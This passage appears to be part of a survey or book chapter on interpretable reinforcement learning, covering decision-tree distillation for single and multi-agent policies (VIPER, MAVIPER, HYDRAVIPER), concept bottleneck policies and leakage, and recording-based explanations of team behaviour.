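Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could check, and they demonstrated this on a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their method, VIPER, produced a decision tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in ordinary tests. They then wrote the tree and the rules of the game as equations and inequalities, and had a solver search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. The solver found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen.

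The researchers traced the fault to a group of situations in which the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses from any of the permitted starting positions. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers could not rule out other faults in it.

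A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to understand. The perfect tree for Atari Pong has 384 tests and 385 leaves. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A reader can easily follow one decision through such a tree but couldn't keep the whole policy in mind.

The Atari experiment also shows how a good surrogate can be a poor explanation. The expert's input was the picture, whereas the tree's input was a few named quantities that describe the ball and the agent's own paddle. None of them describes the opponent's paddle, so the tree cannot rely on it the way the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues did. If the expert did rely on it, the tree reproduced the expert's moves but not the reasons for them. The tree would then be a safer player than the network, but someone who read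 it to understand the network would reach the wrong conclusion.

### Three good trees can make a bad team

The simplest way to extend VIPER to a team is to apply it to each agent separately. Milani and colleagues call this IVIPER. While it trains a tree for the first robot, the experts control the second and third. It weights each state by how much the first robot could lose by acting badly while its teammates act like experts. It then trains trees for the other two robots in the same way.

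The researchers measured the results in two ways, both as fractions of the team's performance when experts control every agent:

individual ratio = (performance with one tree among experts) / (performance with experts only)

joint ratio = (performance with trees for the whole team) / (performance with experts only)

With trees of depth 6, IVIPER's individual ratios were above 0.75 in all three test tasks, except for the lone adversary in a game described below. IVIPER is therefore a reasonable choice if only one agent needs a readable policy.

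Replacing the whole team's networks is harder because the errors combine. If three trees each choose the right move 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. The trees' training also doesn't prepare them for one another's errors. The second robot's tree learned what to do beside a first robot that always reached its target on time. When a tree controls the first robot and it arrives late or goes to the wrong target, the second robot's tree may have no training examples of that situation.

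Small trees also contain only a few tests each, so they can't use most of what their agents could observe, and trees trained separately may all leave out the same information.

### Growing the trees together

Milani and colleagues' main algorithm, MAVIPER, trains the whole team's trees together. Unlike in IVIPER, the current trees all play together when the algorithm collects new examples, so each tree's examples include the results of its teammates' mistakes. MAVIPER also weights each state by the loss from a robot's worst action, averaged over all the actions that its teammates might take, whereas IVIPER calculates the weight as if the teammates act like experts.

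The third change is that the algorithm grows the trees together, adding one level to each robot's tree in turn. Before it chooses a new test, it predicts whether each robot's finished tree would act correctly in each training example. Because the trees are still incomplete, it makes the prediction with a temporary tree fitted to the examples that reach the same point. With three robots, it keeps an example only if it predicts that at least two of them will act correctly. One robot's correct move may help little if the others go wrong, so the algorithm uses the few available tests for situations that the team can handle.

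One of the test games, physical deception, requires this sort of coordination. Two defenders guard two targets from an adversary, and only the defenders know which target is real. They succeed if they cover both targets at the same time. In another game, two predators chase two faster prey. The table gives results for teams of depth-4 trees against neural opponents.

| Team | Measure | Neural experts | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Trees fitted to recordings |
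|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | share of episodes in which they succeed | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Predators | contacts with prey per episode | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

These figures give MAVIPER's defenders a joint ratio of 0.84 and IVIPER's 0.36. For the predators, the ratios are 0.54 and 0.35, so even MAVIPER lost almost half the performance in the harder game. The prey, which hardly need to coordinate, lost much less performance as trees. Neural predators touched MAVIPER's prey 2.78 times per episode, compared with 2.54 for neural prey. In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER's teams beat all the other trees at every depth tested, although single trees from the different methods had performed about equally well alongside experts.

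To find out why the defenders improved, Milani and colleagues measured how much each tree relied on each target's position. In five training runs, IVIPER's two defenders both relied mostly on the real target, which left the decoy uncovered and could show the adversary which target was real. With MAVIPER, one defender usually relied on the first target and the other on the second. Which defender takes which target is a convention, like the choice of lever 4, but a reader can discover this one by comparing two short trees.

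The success rate makes the defenders look somewhat better than they are. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets for a single time step, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real target for a single time step, so both sides can succeed in the same episode. The neural adversary reached the real target in 71 per cent of episodes against MAVIPER's defenders and 62 per cent against the neural ones.

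### Choosing examples for the team

MAVIPER is slow because it makes many predictions while the trees grow. In a later test on cooperative navigation, it took almost six hours, not counting the time needed to train the experts. HYDRAVIPER, which Chen and colleagues introduced, took less than four minutes and produced equally good trees.

HYDRAVIPER fits each tree separately, as IVIPER does, but all the trees in a team learn from the same set of examples. It chooses the examples with a team-level weight, where Q̄ is the average of the team members' action values:

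w(s) = Q̄(s, experts' joint action) − Q̄(s, worst joint action)

Suppose two neighbouring junctions each have a value of 10 when both use the experts' signals. Under the worst combination of signals, the first junction's value falls only to 9.9, but the second's falls to 2 because traffic backs up there. If the state were weighted by the first junction's loss alone, its weight would be 0.1, and that junction's tree would almost never train on it. The team's average value falls from 10 to 5.95, so the team-level weight is 4.05, and both trees train on the state often.

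HYDRAVIPER also saves simulation time by discarding states that have almost no weight because no combination of actions makes much difference. These states would have almost no weight in later rounds either, since the weights depend only on the experts, which do not change. The method then runs only enough new episodes to replace the discarded states. This leaves more of its simulation budget for later rounds, when the trees are better and reach the kinds of states they will face in use.

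At the end, the algorithm has 100 candidate sets of trees and must find the best. Testing them all equally would waste time on the obviously bad ones. It therefore tests each set a few times, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest score on this formula:

average return so far + √(c · ln B / n)

B is the total number of test episodes, n is the number this set has had, and c is a constant. The second term is large for sets with few tests, so a promising set gets tested again after an unlucky start.

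HYDRAVIPER has to try every combination of the team's actions to find the worst joint action. The seven Ingolstadt junctions have 1,944 combinations. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the junctions into two groups of neighbours and calculated the weights for each group separately. The larger group had 72 combinations and the smaller had 27, so the algorithm had to try 99 per state instead of 1,944. Total running time fell by 47 per cent, and the queues stayed about the same length. When the researchers assigned junctions to groups at random, the results varied widely.

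They also tried grouping junctions by influence, measured by how far one junction's worst signal would lower another's value. This put some non-adjacent junctions in the same group and gave slightly better results. Both ways of grouping bring back a weaker form of IVIPER's problem, because HYDRAVIPER assumes that the junctions in the other group act like experts when it weights one group's states and selects that group's final trees. All the trees still act together while it collects examples.

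### Trees that beat their teachers

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two particle games and two traffic simulations based on real roads. All the trees had a depth of at most 4. Times are in seconds, and lower is better for everything except the defenders' reward.

| Task | Measure | Neural experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 3 robots | penalty | 122.67 | 160.87 | 144.35 | 144.48 |
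| | time | – | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 |
| Physical deception, 2 defenders | reward | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| | time | – | 2,017 | 11,782 | 1,174 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | queue length | 18.94 | 22.06 | 25.85 | 16.72 |
| | time | – | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | queue length | 23.01 | 21.51 | 24.26 | 19.77 |
| | time | – | 75,928 | 58,676 | 11,264 |

In cooperative navigation, none of the tree methods matched the expert networks, and HYDRAVIPER's trees incurred an 18 per cent larger penalty than the networks. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees left queues 14 per cent shorter than the networks did, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals for Cologne do overlap, so the trees may only have equalled the networks there.

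A student can beat its teacher because the algorithm generates 100 sets of trees and keeps the set that performs best in the simulator, not the one that most closely matches the experts. The traffic experts were networks trained for 500 episodes, and longer training or a different method might have produced better ones. The Ingolstadt result therefore shows that small trees can control these seven junctions well, but not that they can beat every network.

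Trees of depth 4 gave better results than trees of depths 2 and 3 in cooperative navigation, where a robot has to account for both its teammates and the targets. Depth 5 was slightly worse than depth 4 in all four tasks. The researchers suspect that they had too few examples to coordinate the larger trees, since they ran this comparison with a reduced simulation budget. HYDRAVIPER still performs well with such budgets. With a tenth of the episodes, its Ingolstadt trees averaged a queue length of 21.87 after less than two hours of training.

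### Reading a junction's rules

The tree that Chen and colleagues print for one Ingolstadt junction has ten tests and eleven leaves. Each test compares a threshold with the number of vehicles queueing for one movement, such as northbound traffic going straight on. Each leaf specifies one of three signal phases, which determine the movements that get a green light.

The first test compares the number of vehicles waiting to turn left from the westbound side street with a threshold of 1.5. A traffic engineer could read the tree's general plan as managing north–south traffic on the main road when at most one car is waiting to make that turn, and dealing with traffic turning out of the side street when two or more are waiting. The remaining tests use other queues, or higher thresholds for the same queue, to choose a phase.

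The engineer can also see that no test checks how long a vehicle has been waiting, and can trace the relevant paths to find out whether a single car on the side street could be stuck at a red light while the main road is busy. If it could, adding a test near the top might solve the problem, as it did in the simplified Pong.

But the tree does not show why the threshold is 1.5. The algorithm chose that number to fit examples whose weights depended on all the junctions in the team. The tree uses only the queues at its own junction, so it contains no record of how its decisions affect the next junction. The information that coordinated the agents is gone once training ends, as is the mixing network in QMIX.

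Reading the whole team's policy is also much more work than reading one tree. Seven trees of depth 4 can have a total of 105 tests and 112 leaves. An engineer who wants to know what all seven junctions will do at one moment needs up to 28 comparisons, which is manageable. Understanding what they will do over the next ten minutes is much harder, because each signal changes the queues that the other trees use as inputs. The seven trees could in principle reach 16⁷ (about 268 million) combinations of leaves, although many would never occur. To explain why a jam formed, the engineer would probably still need the simulator.

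Chen and colleagues measured performance and running time but did not test whether people understand the trees. They say that judging the trees' practical usefulness would require user studies. They also say that other researchers have studied traffic systems with dozens or hundreds of junctions, and that in one simulation a single shared neural policy controlled 2,510 traffic lights. If each of those lights had its own depth-4 tree, there could be 37,650 tests to read.

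The method also depends on having named features as inputs, such as positions or queue lengths, which every task in these experiments supplied. A junction with only a camera would need another program, most likely a neural network, to count the cars. The tree would still be readable, but nobody could use it to explain a bad decision caused by an error in the count.

### Trees without a neural teacher

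Even with better weights, imitation can produce a poor policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that this happens when the tree cannot approximate the expert well. The expert may have learned a strategy that takes a tree thousands of tests to copy, even though a simpler one would work nearly as well.

That paper's alternative changes the task so that the agent can choose a feature to test as well as take ordinary actions. The agent builds a decision tree this way as it learns to act. A neural network can guide the learning, but the finished policy is a tree. Milani and colleagues warn that the extra choices make the learning problem more complex, which is a particular drawback when several agents are learning at once.

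Older methods that learn trees directly did badly in comparisons with imitation. Bastani and colleagues tested one, fitted Q-iteration, on balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 episodes it scored 104.3 out of 200, while VIPER reached the maximum with a three-node tree. In physical deception, defenders trained with a version of fitted Q-iteration almost never covered both targets, although Milani and colleagues acknowledge that it might have done better if they had divided the continuous inputs into different ranges.

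Evolving trees has worked better for larger teams. In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca evolved trees for Battlefield, a game in which two teams of 12 agents fight on a grid with walls. Each team is larger than the seven-agent team in Ingolstadt, which Chen and colleagues describe as, to their knowledge, the largest coordinated team in interpretable multi-agent learning.

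Each candidate tree starts as a list of 500 whole numbers, which a fixed set of rules translates into tests such as "is the density of enemies to the left below 0.3?" The leaves start empty, and over 400 practice episodes each agent learns by trial and error which action to take at each leaf. The algorithm scores the tree by the 70th percentile of the agent's returns, which favours trees that do well once the agent has learned its actions, without giving too much credit to a few lucky episodes. It then recombines and randomly changes the number lists of high-scoring trees to produce the next generation.

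In one version, each of the 12 agents has its own population of trees. At the end of each generation, the algorithm copies the best tree from one population into the others, so a useful set of tests can spread through the team. The best evolved teams eliminated all their opponents in up to 98 per cent of episodes. But the opponents moved at random, so the result does not show how the trees would do against a capable team. The researchers also replaced the game's raw observations with 34 features they designed by hand. With 60 candidate teams and 40 generations, one run took 960,000 practice episodes and about 30 hours on a 16-core computer.

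In *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023) used fewer populations by having groups of agents share one. In the extreme case, all 12 agents have the same tests, but each still learns its own actions for the leaves. An analyst then studies one set of tests and compares 12 lists of actions, which is less work than reading 12 unrelated trees. They also tried starting evolution from a simple handwritten tree that checks each direction for enemies and obstacles. They found fairly effective policies in most of the settings they tried.

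Another way to deal with a large set of readable policies is to measure how similar they are. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract logical rules from each agent's behaviour and calculate how much two agents' rules differ in wording and in meaning. Because the rules are post-hoc explanations, they also measure how often each rule matches what the agent does. They apply the method to cooperating warehouse robots and to a game with an adversary, and use the differences to look for agents that have specialised or come to act alike. They describe the extension of tree-based and similar methods to multi-agent learning as "emergent and underexplored".

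## Making a policy decide through named concepts

If an agent has only a camera, a decision tree needs another program to turn the images into named inputs. A concept bottleneck puts both parts in one policy. The first part turns the observation into a short list of named quantities, called concepts, and the second chooses an action from that list alone.

### From observations to concepts to actions

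Early versions of this idea recognised faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it for modern networks, with predictions of the form:

prediction = f(g(x))

The function g turns the input x into concepts, and f turns the concepts into a prediction. In one task, x is an X-ray of a knee, g estimates ten clinical quantities such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and f predicts how severe the arthritis is. The bottleneck's typical error was 0.418, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. In a second task, identifying 200 species of bird, the bottleneck used 112 concepts and was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

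In a policy, f outputs an action. Training adds a second term to the usual reward-based loss:

loss = L(reward) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

The second term trains each unit to match its label. If the third unit is supposed to give a teammate's horizontal position, training penalises it for any difference from the true position. Without this term, the third unit would have no set meaning, like the units in the 2015 Atari network. The constant λ sets the weight of concept accuracy relative to reward.

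A researcher can then overwrite one concept and watch what the policy does. Suppose a robot swerves when its estimate of the distance to the nearest robot is 0.1. If it drives straight when the researcher changes the estimate to 2, the estimate caused the swerve. A probe on an ordinary network, by contrast, may decode a distance the policy never uses.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and supply their correct values during training. In a simulator, a program can read the values from the game state, but elsewhere people may have to label examples by hand. The list of concepts also has to be complete enough for the task, since the second part of the policy receives only these values.

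### Objects and relations in Atari games

The readable agent that exposed the shortcut in Pong is a SCoBot, short for "successive concept bottleneck agent". It uses a list of objects with properties such as type, size, and current and previous positions. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as an object's speed. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network with PPO to choose actions from the relations, then use VIPER to replace the network with a decision tree.

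The relations mainly help the tree. Each test in a tree compares one number with a threshold, so a tree that receives the heights of the ball and the paddle separately needs many tests to work out which is higher. If it receives the difference between them, it needs only one. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Versions that kept the neural network did clearly worse in only one game, because a network can compute the differences itself.

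The table compares SCoBots with pixel-based agents that use the 2015 network. "Guided" agents received only the objects, relations and actions that the researchers thought useful. In some games they also received an extra reward.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel-based PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
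| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Even without guidance, SCoBots scored higher than the pixel-based agents in seven games, although the differences in Bowling and Pong are smaller than the variation between runs. The pixel-based agents were not an especially strong baseline. All the agents trained on only 20 million frames, and the same pixel-based method scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo in the older version of the games, which does not randomly repeat actions.

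The comparison is also uneven because, as in the Pong tests, the SCoBots got a nearly perfect list of objects from the console's memory through a program called OCAtari. The scores therefore show that a policy can play these games well from named quantities, but not that a network can extract those quantities from the screen reliably enough. Delfosse and colleagues mention earlier work in which performance dropped when a learned detector replaced OCAtari after training. They also note that a list of objects leaves out some things a player needs, such as the routes through the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

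### Misinforming one cook about the other

*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, applied concept bottlenecks to teams of agents. Grupen's thesis gives a fuller account, with agents in small grid worlds. Each agent receives its position, its direction and a colour image of the 5 × 5 squares around it. In a cooking game, it has to estimate where both cooks are, which way they are facing, what they are carrying and how far along the soup is.

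Grupen trained ten policies for this game, then replaced all of an agent's estimates about its teammate with fixed values. The reward collapsed for a team in which one cook fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes and served the soup. It hardly changed for a team whose cooks worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter, the reward fell almost to zero for every policy. The intervention can therefore distinguish agents that coordinate from agents that work independently.

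He next changed one estimate at a time in the team that coordinated. Only changes to the estimate of the teammate's orientation, the direction it was facing, affected how the agents worked. They kept working normally when they were wrong about where their teammate was or what it was carrying.

This surprising result might have occurred only because the network never encountered the fixed value in training, so Grupen repeated the test with a direction the agent had often estimated and with others it had rarely estimated. Performance fell in both cases. He also trained new agents without the orientation concept, which came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen concludes that the learned coordination is brittle because it depends on one very specific signal, much like the conventions in Hanabi. A new partner who did the same job but faced another way might disrupt it.

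The same kind of test can identify "lazy" agents, which contribute nothing to the team. Grupen replaced an agent's estimates about itself, such as its own position. With these replaced, a productive cook can no longer do its job, so the team's reward falls. In one team the reward did not change, and recordings showed that one of the cooks never moved. The test takes far fewer episodes than calculating Shapley values, but it can make a useful agent look lazy if a teammate takes over when that agent fails, as when either of two robots can press the same button.

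Interventions can also reveal roles. In a game of capture the flag, one red agent did worse only when misinformed about itself, its own flag or the blue attacker. Its teammate did worse when misinformed about any of the players or either flag. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and recordings confirmed this.

A harder case came from Clean Up, in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together under interventions, as if the two were coordinating. Grupen then fitted a graph that links interventions with similar effects. It linked Agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution to Agent 1's estimate of Agent 4's orientation, but showed no link between Agents 1 and 2. In the recordings, Agent 4 left to clean the river, and Agent 1 moved in to eat the apples that appeared where Agent 4 had been. When either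 estimate was wrong, Agent 1 got in Agent 2's way, which explains why their rewards moved together. This account also depends on the recordings, because the graph only shows which interventions have similar effects.

The concepts did not reduce the reward when λ was 0.5 or less. Performance dropped when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in every environment except the easiest, because training then improved the estimates but made the actions worse.

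### A channel around the bottleneck

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell et al., 2023) tests what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. In its game of tag, a team of defenders tries to keep attackers away from a goal. The defenders learn with MAPPO, while the attackers follow scripts that make them sweep in from the left or the right, or move at random.

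The full set of concepts are each attacker's relative position and orientation, whether it is close enough to tag, which attacker to pursue, and which script the attackers are following. A "hard" policy acts on these concepts alone. A "soft" policy has only the last three kinds, plus a channel of unlabelled numbers that bypasses the bottleneck. With two defenders, the soft policy has 9 concept units and 23 unlabelled ones.

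The table gives the defenders' win rates. In the "corrected" columns, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the correct one at each time step.

| Game | No concepts | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

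Requiring the policy to use named concepts seems to have improved it enormously in simulation, but the policy without concepts was a poor baseline. It had learned to drive in circles, tagging constantly, whatever the attackers did. The policies that used concepts were also given correct concept values during training, and an expert had picked those concepts for the task. The result shows that good labels can make learning easier, but not that a bottleneck beats a well-trained ordinary policy.

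Named units helped locate a fault in the hard policy when the researchers moved it from simulation to real robots. Its win rate fell from 83 to 25 per cent, and its squared error for orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48. Correcting all the concepts raised the win rate to 95 per cent, and correcting only position and orientation raised it to 80 per cent. The part that chose actions still worked, so the fault was in the part that estimated the concepts. Each policy was tested for only 20 episodes, but the effect is large. The robots' observations already contained every agent's position and orientation from a motion-capture system, so a simple formula could have supplied those two concepts.

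The soft policy had no position or orientation units to correct, although it evidently used that information. A hard policy with the same three kinds of concept but no channel won 23 per cent of simulated games with two defenders. Adding the channel raised this to 51 per cent, though results varied widely between training runs. Much of the information that mattered for the soft policy's decisions was therefore in the 23 unnamed numbers.

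Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep the channel from duplicating the concepts by removing correlations between the two, a step called whitening. This is a weak guarantee because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if a concept is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, it has zero correlation with its square, yet completely determines it. The researchers whitened only partly, because full whitening made training less stable. They suggest that a policy becomes less interpretable as its channel gets larger, but did not measure this.

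### Concepts that nobody has named

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, do without labels altogether. In their method, ELV, each agent has a recurrent memory of 64 numbers, from which the network fills 16 concept "slots". For each slot it computes one list of 16 numbers for "present", another for "absent", and a probability p that mixes them:

c = p · c(present) + (1 − p) · c(absent)

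Nobody specifies what a slot should represent. During training, one decoder learns to reconstruct the agent's observation from its slots, and a second learns to reconstruct the state of the whole game from a 32-number summary of all the agents' slots. The agents share the networks that produce the slots, which encourages each slot to mean the same thing for every agent. The policy then weights each slot by its relevance to the summary and to the other agents' slots, and calculates action values from the weighted sum.

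ELV with QMIX's mixing network earned more reward than ordinary QMIX in a foraging game in which agents must combine their strength to collect food. In StarCraft, it won more than 90 per cent of battles on a very hard map where eight units face nine, and 100 per cent on six easy maps, where several competing methods did nearly as well. ELV also worked with VDN, which almost never won on two of the hardest maps until ELV replaced its agents' networks.

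Some of this improvement comes from exploration and has little to do with interpretability. ELV encourages agents to explore by giving them a bonus for reaching situations where the next concepts are hard to predict. Without the bonus, the win rate on the eight-against-nine map dropped sharply.

ELV's agents may also have more information than agents trained with competing methods. ELV computes its summary from every agent's slots, and in the published equations and pseudocode, the agents use this summary to choose actions both during and after training. Each agent would then have to send 256 numbers to the others at every step, although Sun and colleagues describe the execution as decentralised. QMIX agents act on their own observations alone. In the foraging game, ELV did much better than the competing method MA²E when agents could see only two or four squares away, and about equally well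 when they could see eight. Pooling what the agents see would produce the same pattern, though Sun and colleagues credit the concepts.

As evidence that the slots are interpretable, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched each part to one slot. For a battle between three friendly units and five enemies, this labelled 11 of the 16 slots, with labels such as "enemy unit 1 tracking" and "movement direction". Because the matching must give every part its own slot, it would produce a tidy list even if each slot affected many parts. The heat map of the measurements is better evidence, and it shows fairly distinct blocks.

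They also fixed p at 0 or 1 for one slot at a time and played ten games with each setting. The unmodified policy won all ten.

| Slot's label | Games won with p = 0 | Games won with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The agent's own state | 0 | 6 |
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Enemy 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Enemy 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Teammate 2 | 9 | 9 |

The large drops show that the policy uses these slots, but not that the labels are right. All five enemies are units of the same type, yet losing the slot for enemy 3 did far more damage than losing the slot for enemy 5. The team may always attack in the same order, or the slot for enemy 3 may contain much more than its label suggests. A better test would fix that slot and check whether the agents stop responding to enemy 3 in particular. Even that would be less clear than overwriting a named concept, because the "present" and "absent"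 lists both depend on the agent's memory and keep changing when p is fixed.

The third piece of evidence is the activation of the slot for enemy 1 during one episode. It fell as the enemy moved away, rose when the enemy came back and dropped when the enemy died. This fits the label well, but it is only one slot in one episode. Sun and colleagues did not test whether people can use the labels to predict what the agents will do.

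### Hidden information in the concepts

Even a concept with a name and a label can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which is called leakage. Suppose the true value of "teammate has soup" is 1, and the network outputs 0.91 when the pot is nearly ready and 0.97 when it isn't. Both values are close to 1, so the concept loss is small, but the second part of the policy can learn to treat them differently. A person who reads "teammate has soup: yes" wouldn't know that the number also depends on the pot.

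Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower the score or necessarily make the concepts inaccurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image model that predicts whether a person is male and hides the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model exceeds what its concepts should allow:

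leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy with the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 70 per cent accuracy and the model reaches 80 per cent, the extra 10 points must come from other information hidden in the model's concept values. Correcting those values can then make the model worse, because it erases that information.

Another way to measure leakage is to compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value reveals. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) did this for four kinds of image classifier, with one training run each. Ordinary concept bottlenecks scored 0.052, and a type that represents each concept by a list of numbers, as ELV does, scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't mean a model's decisions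 are interpretable. These measures can't be applied to ELV's slots, because an unnamed slot has no true value to compare with.

Grupen tested for leakage by replacing the Clean Up agents' estimate of every concept with its true value. Their reward fell only slightly, which he takes as a sign that leakage was small. But true values also correct the agents' errors, which should raise the reward, so a small overall drop could hide a larger loss from removing leaked information. He did not run this test in the cooking game, where the orientation result came from. If the cooks' orientation estimates contained other information about the teammate, overwriting them would have removed that too. The agents trained without orientation might then have encoded the same information in their "has soup" estimates.

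One remedy is to train the two parts separately. In joint training, the second part's errors also change the first part, so training favors concepts that carry extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that this pressure disappears if the first part learns only from concept labels. Grupen tried this in the easiest kitchen by preventing the reward from changing the concept estimates, and the agents earned about as much reward as before. This result is better evidence against heavy leakage in the cooking game than the Clean Up test is, but he did not repeat the orientation test on those agents.

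Rounding yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1 removes information hidden in the decimals, but it doesn't work for quantities such as position. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence one another and the final answer, so irrelevant concepts cannot affect that answer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unlabelled concepts, on the theory that information leaks into the named ones because the bottleneck has no other room for it. This may reduce leakage into the named concepts, but the policy can then act on the unlabelled ones, as it did in tag. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a direct route for leakage, but notes that models without them can be much less accurate. It is safer to identify the missing information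 and add it as named concepts. In tag, adding position and orientation this way raised the win rate much more than the unnamed channel did.

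## Justifying decisions to the people affected

Suppose learned policies control a district's traffic lights, and a van driver has waited three minutes on a side street while the main road stayed green. The driver complains, and the operator finds in the log that the policy's value was 10.2 for keeping the main road green and 9.8 for switching. The operator could truthfully answer that the network's value for this action was highest, but the same answer would be true of every other decision, good or bad, because this policy always takes the action with the highest value. The driver also couldn't tell from this answer whether the reward counts waiting time on side streets at all.

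People in different roles need different things from an explanation. An engineer wants to find the input or weights behind a bad decision to repair it. The operator, who works alongside the policy, needs to know what it will do next and when to overrule it. The driver wants to know whether the wait had a good reason and what would have shortened it. A regulator has to judge thousands of decisions, most of which nobody complained about, and needs evidence that an outsider can check. The operator's needs also depend on the working arrangement, and *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes people who oversee agents, people whom agents assist, and people and agents who work side by side.

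Heat maps, probes and circuits mostly serve engineers. The others need answers in terms of tasks and events.

### Summarising a team from recordings

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) produce such answers from recordings of a trained team, without using the networks' weights. In their main example, a drone and two ground robots search a grid that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one ground robot, and removing the obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can put out the fire, but the obstacle is in the way.

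The user first lists yes-or-no features, in this case six, which record whether a robot has detected each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. The program then runs the trained policy and describes each robot's situation by its six answers. Three robots could produce 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations, but this team reached only 63. The program counts how often the team moved from one combination to another and turns the counts into probabilities.

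The result is a map with 577 transitions, which is still too large to read. The program therefore looks for the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, and logarithms turn this product into a sum that a standard shortest-path algorithm can minimise:

length of a path = −log p₁ − log p₂ − …

Suppose one path has steps with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and another has steps with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. The first begins with the likelier step, but the second is more probable overall (0.36 against 0.30) and therefore shorter (1.02 against 1.20). In the rescue example, the most probable path passes through eight states. The summary keeps only the moments when the robots complete a task:

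| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | victim | – | fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | victim | obstacle | – |

An operator can read this chart at a glance, but even the most probable path may be uncommon. With five robots, the path had 24 states and so 23 steps. If each step had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole path in only about 9 per cent of runs, although other paths might lead to the same order of tasks.

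### Answering "when", "why not" and "what"

The same recordings can answer questions about particular actions. For "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program separates the situations in which the team carried out the rescue from those in which it did not. It then searches for the shortest yes-or-no statement that distinguishes the two groups. Suppose the rescues happened in three kinds of situation:

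- the drone and ground robot 1 had detected the victim;
- the drone and ground robot 2 had detected the victim;
- all three had detected the victim.

These reduce to one sentence: the drone rescues the victim when the drone and at least one ground robot have detected the victim.

To answer "Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle here?", the program compares the present situation with those in which they did remove it, and reports what is missing. For example, it might report that neither robot has detected the obstacle yet. To answer "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?", it reports the drone's most frequent relevant action.

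Boggess and colleagues first extended an earlier single-robot method to the team. The resulting explanation was that the drone rescues the victim when it has detected the victim and ground robot 1 has not detected the fire, or has not detected the obstacle. That fits the recordings, but the fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue. In the improved version, the user specifies in advance which robots and features matter for each task, and the program ignores the rest. This version is also faster. With 19 warehouse robots, it took less than four seconds to answer a "when" question, while the first version had not finished after an hour.

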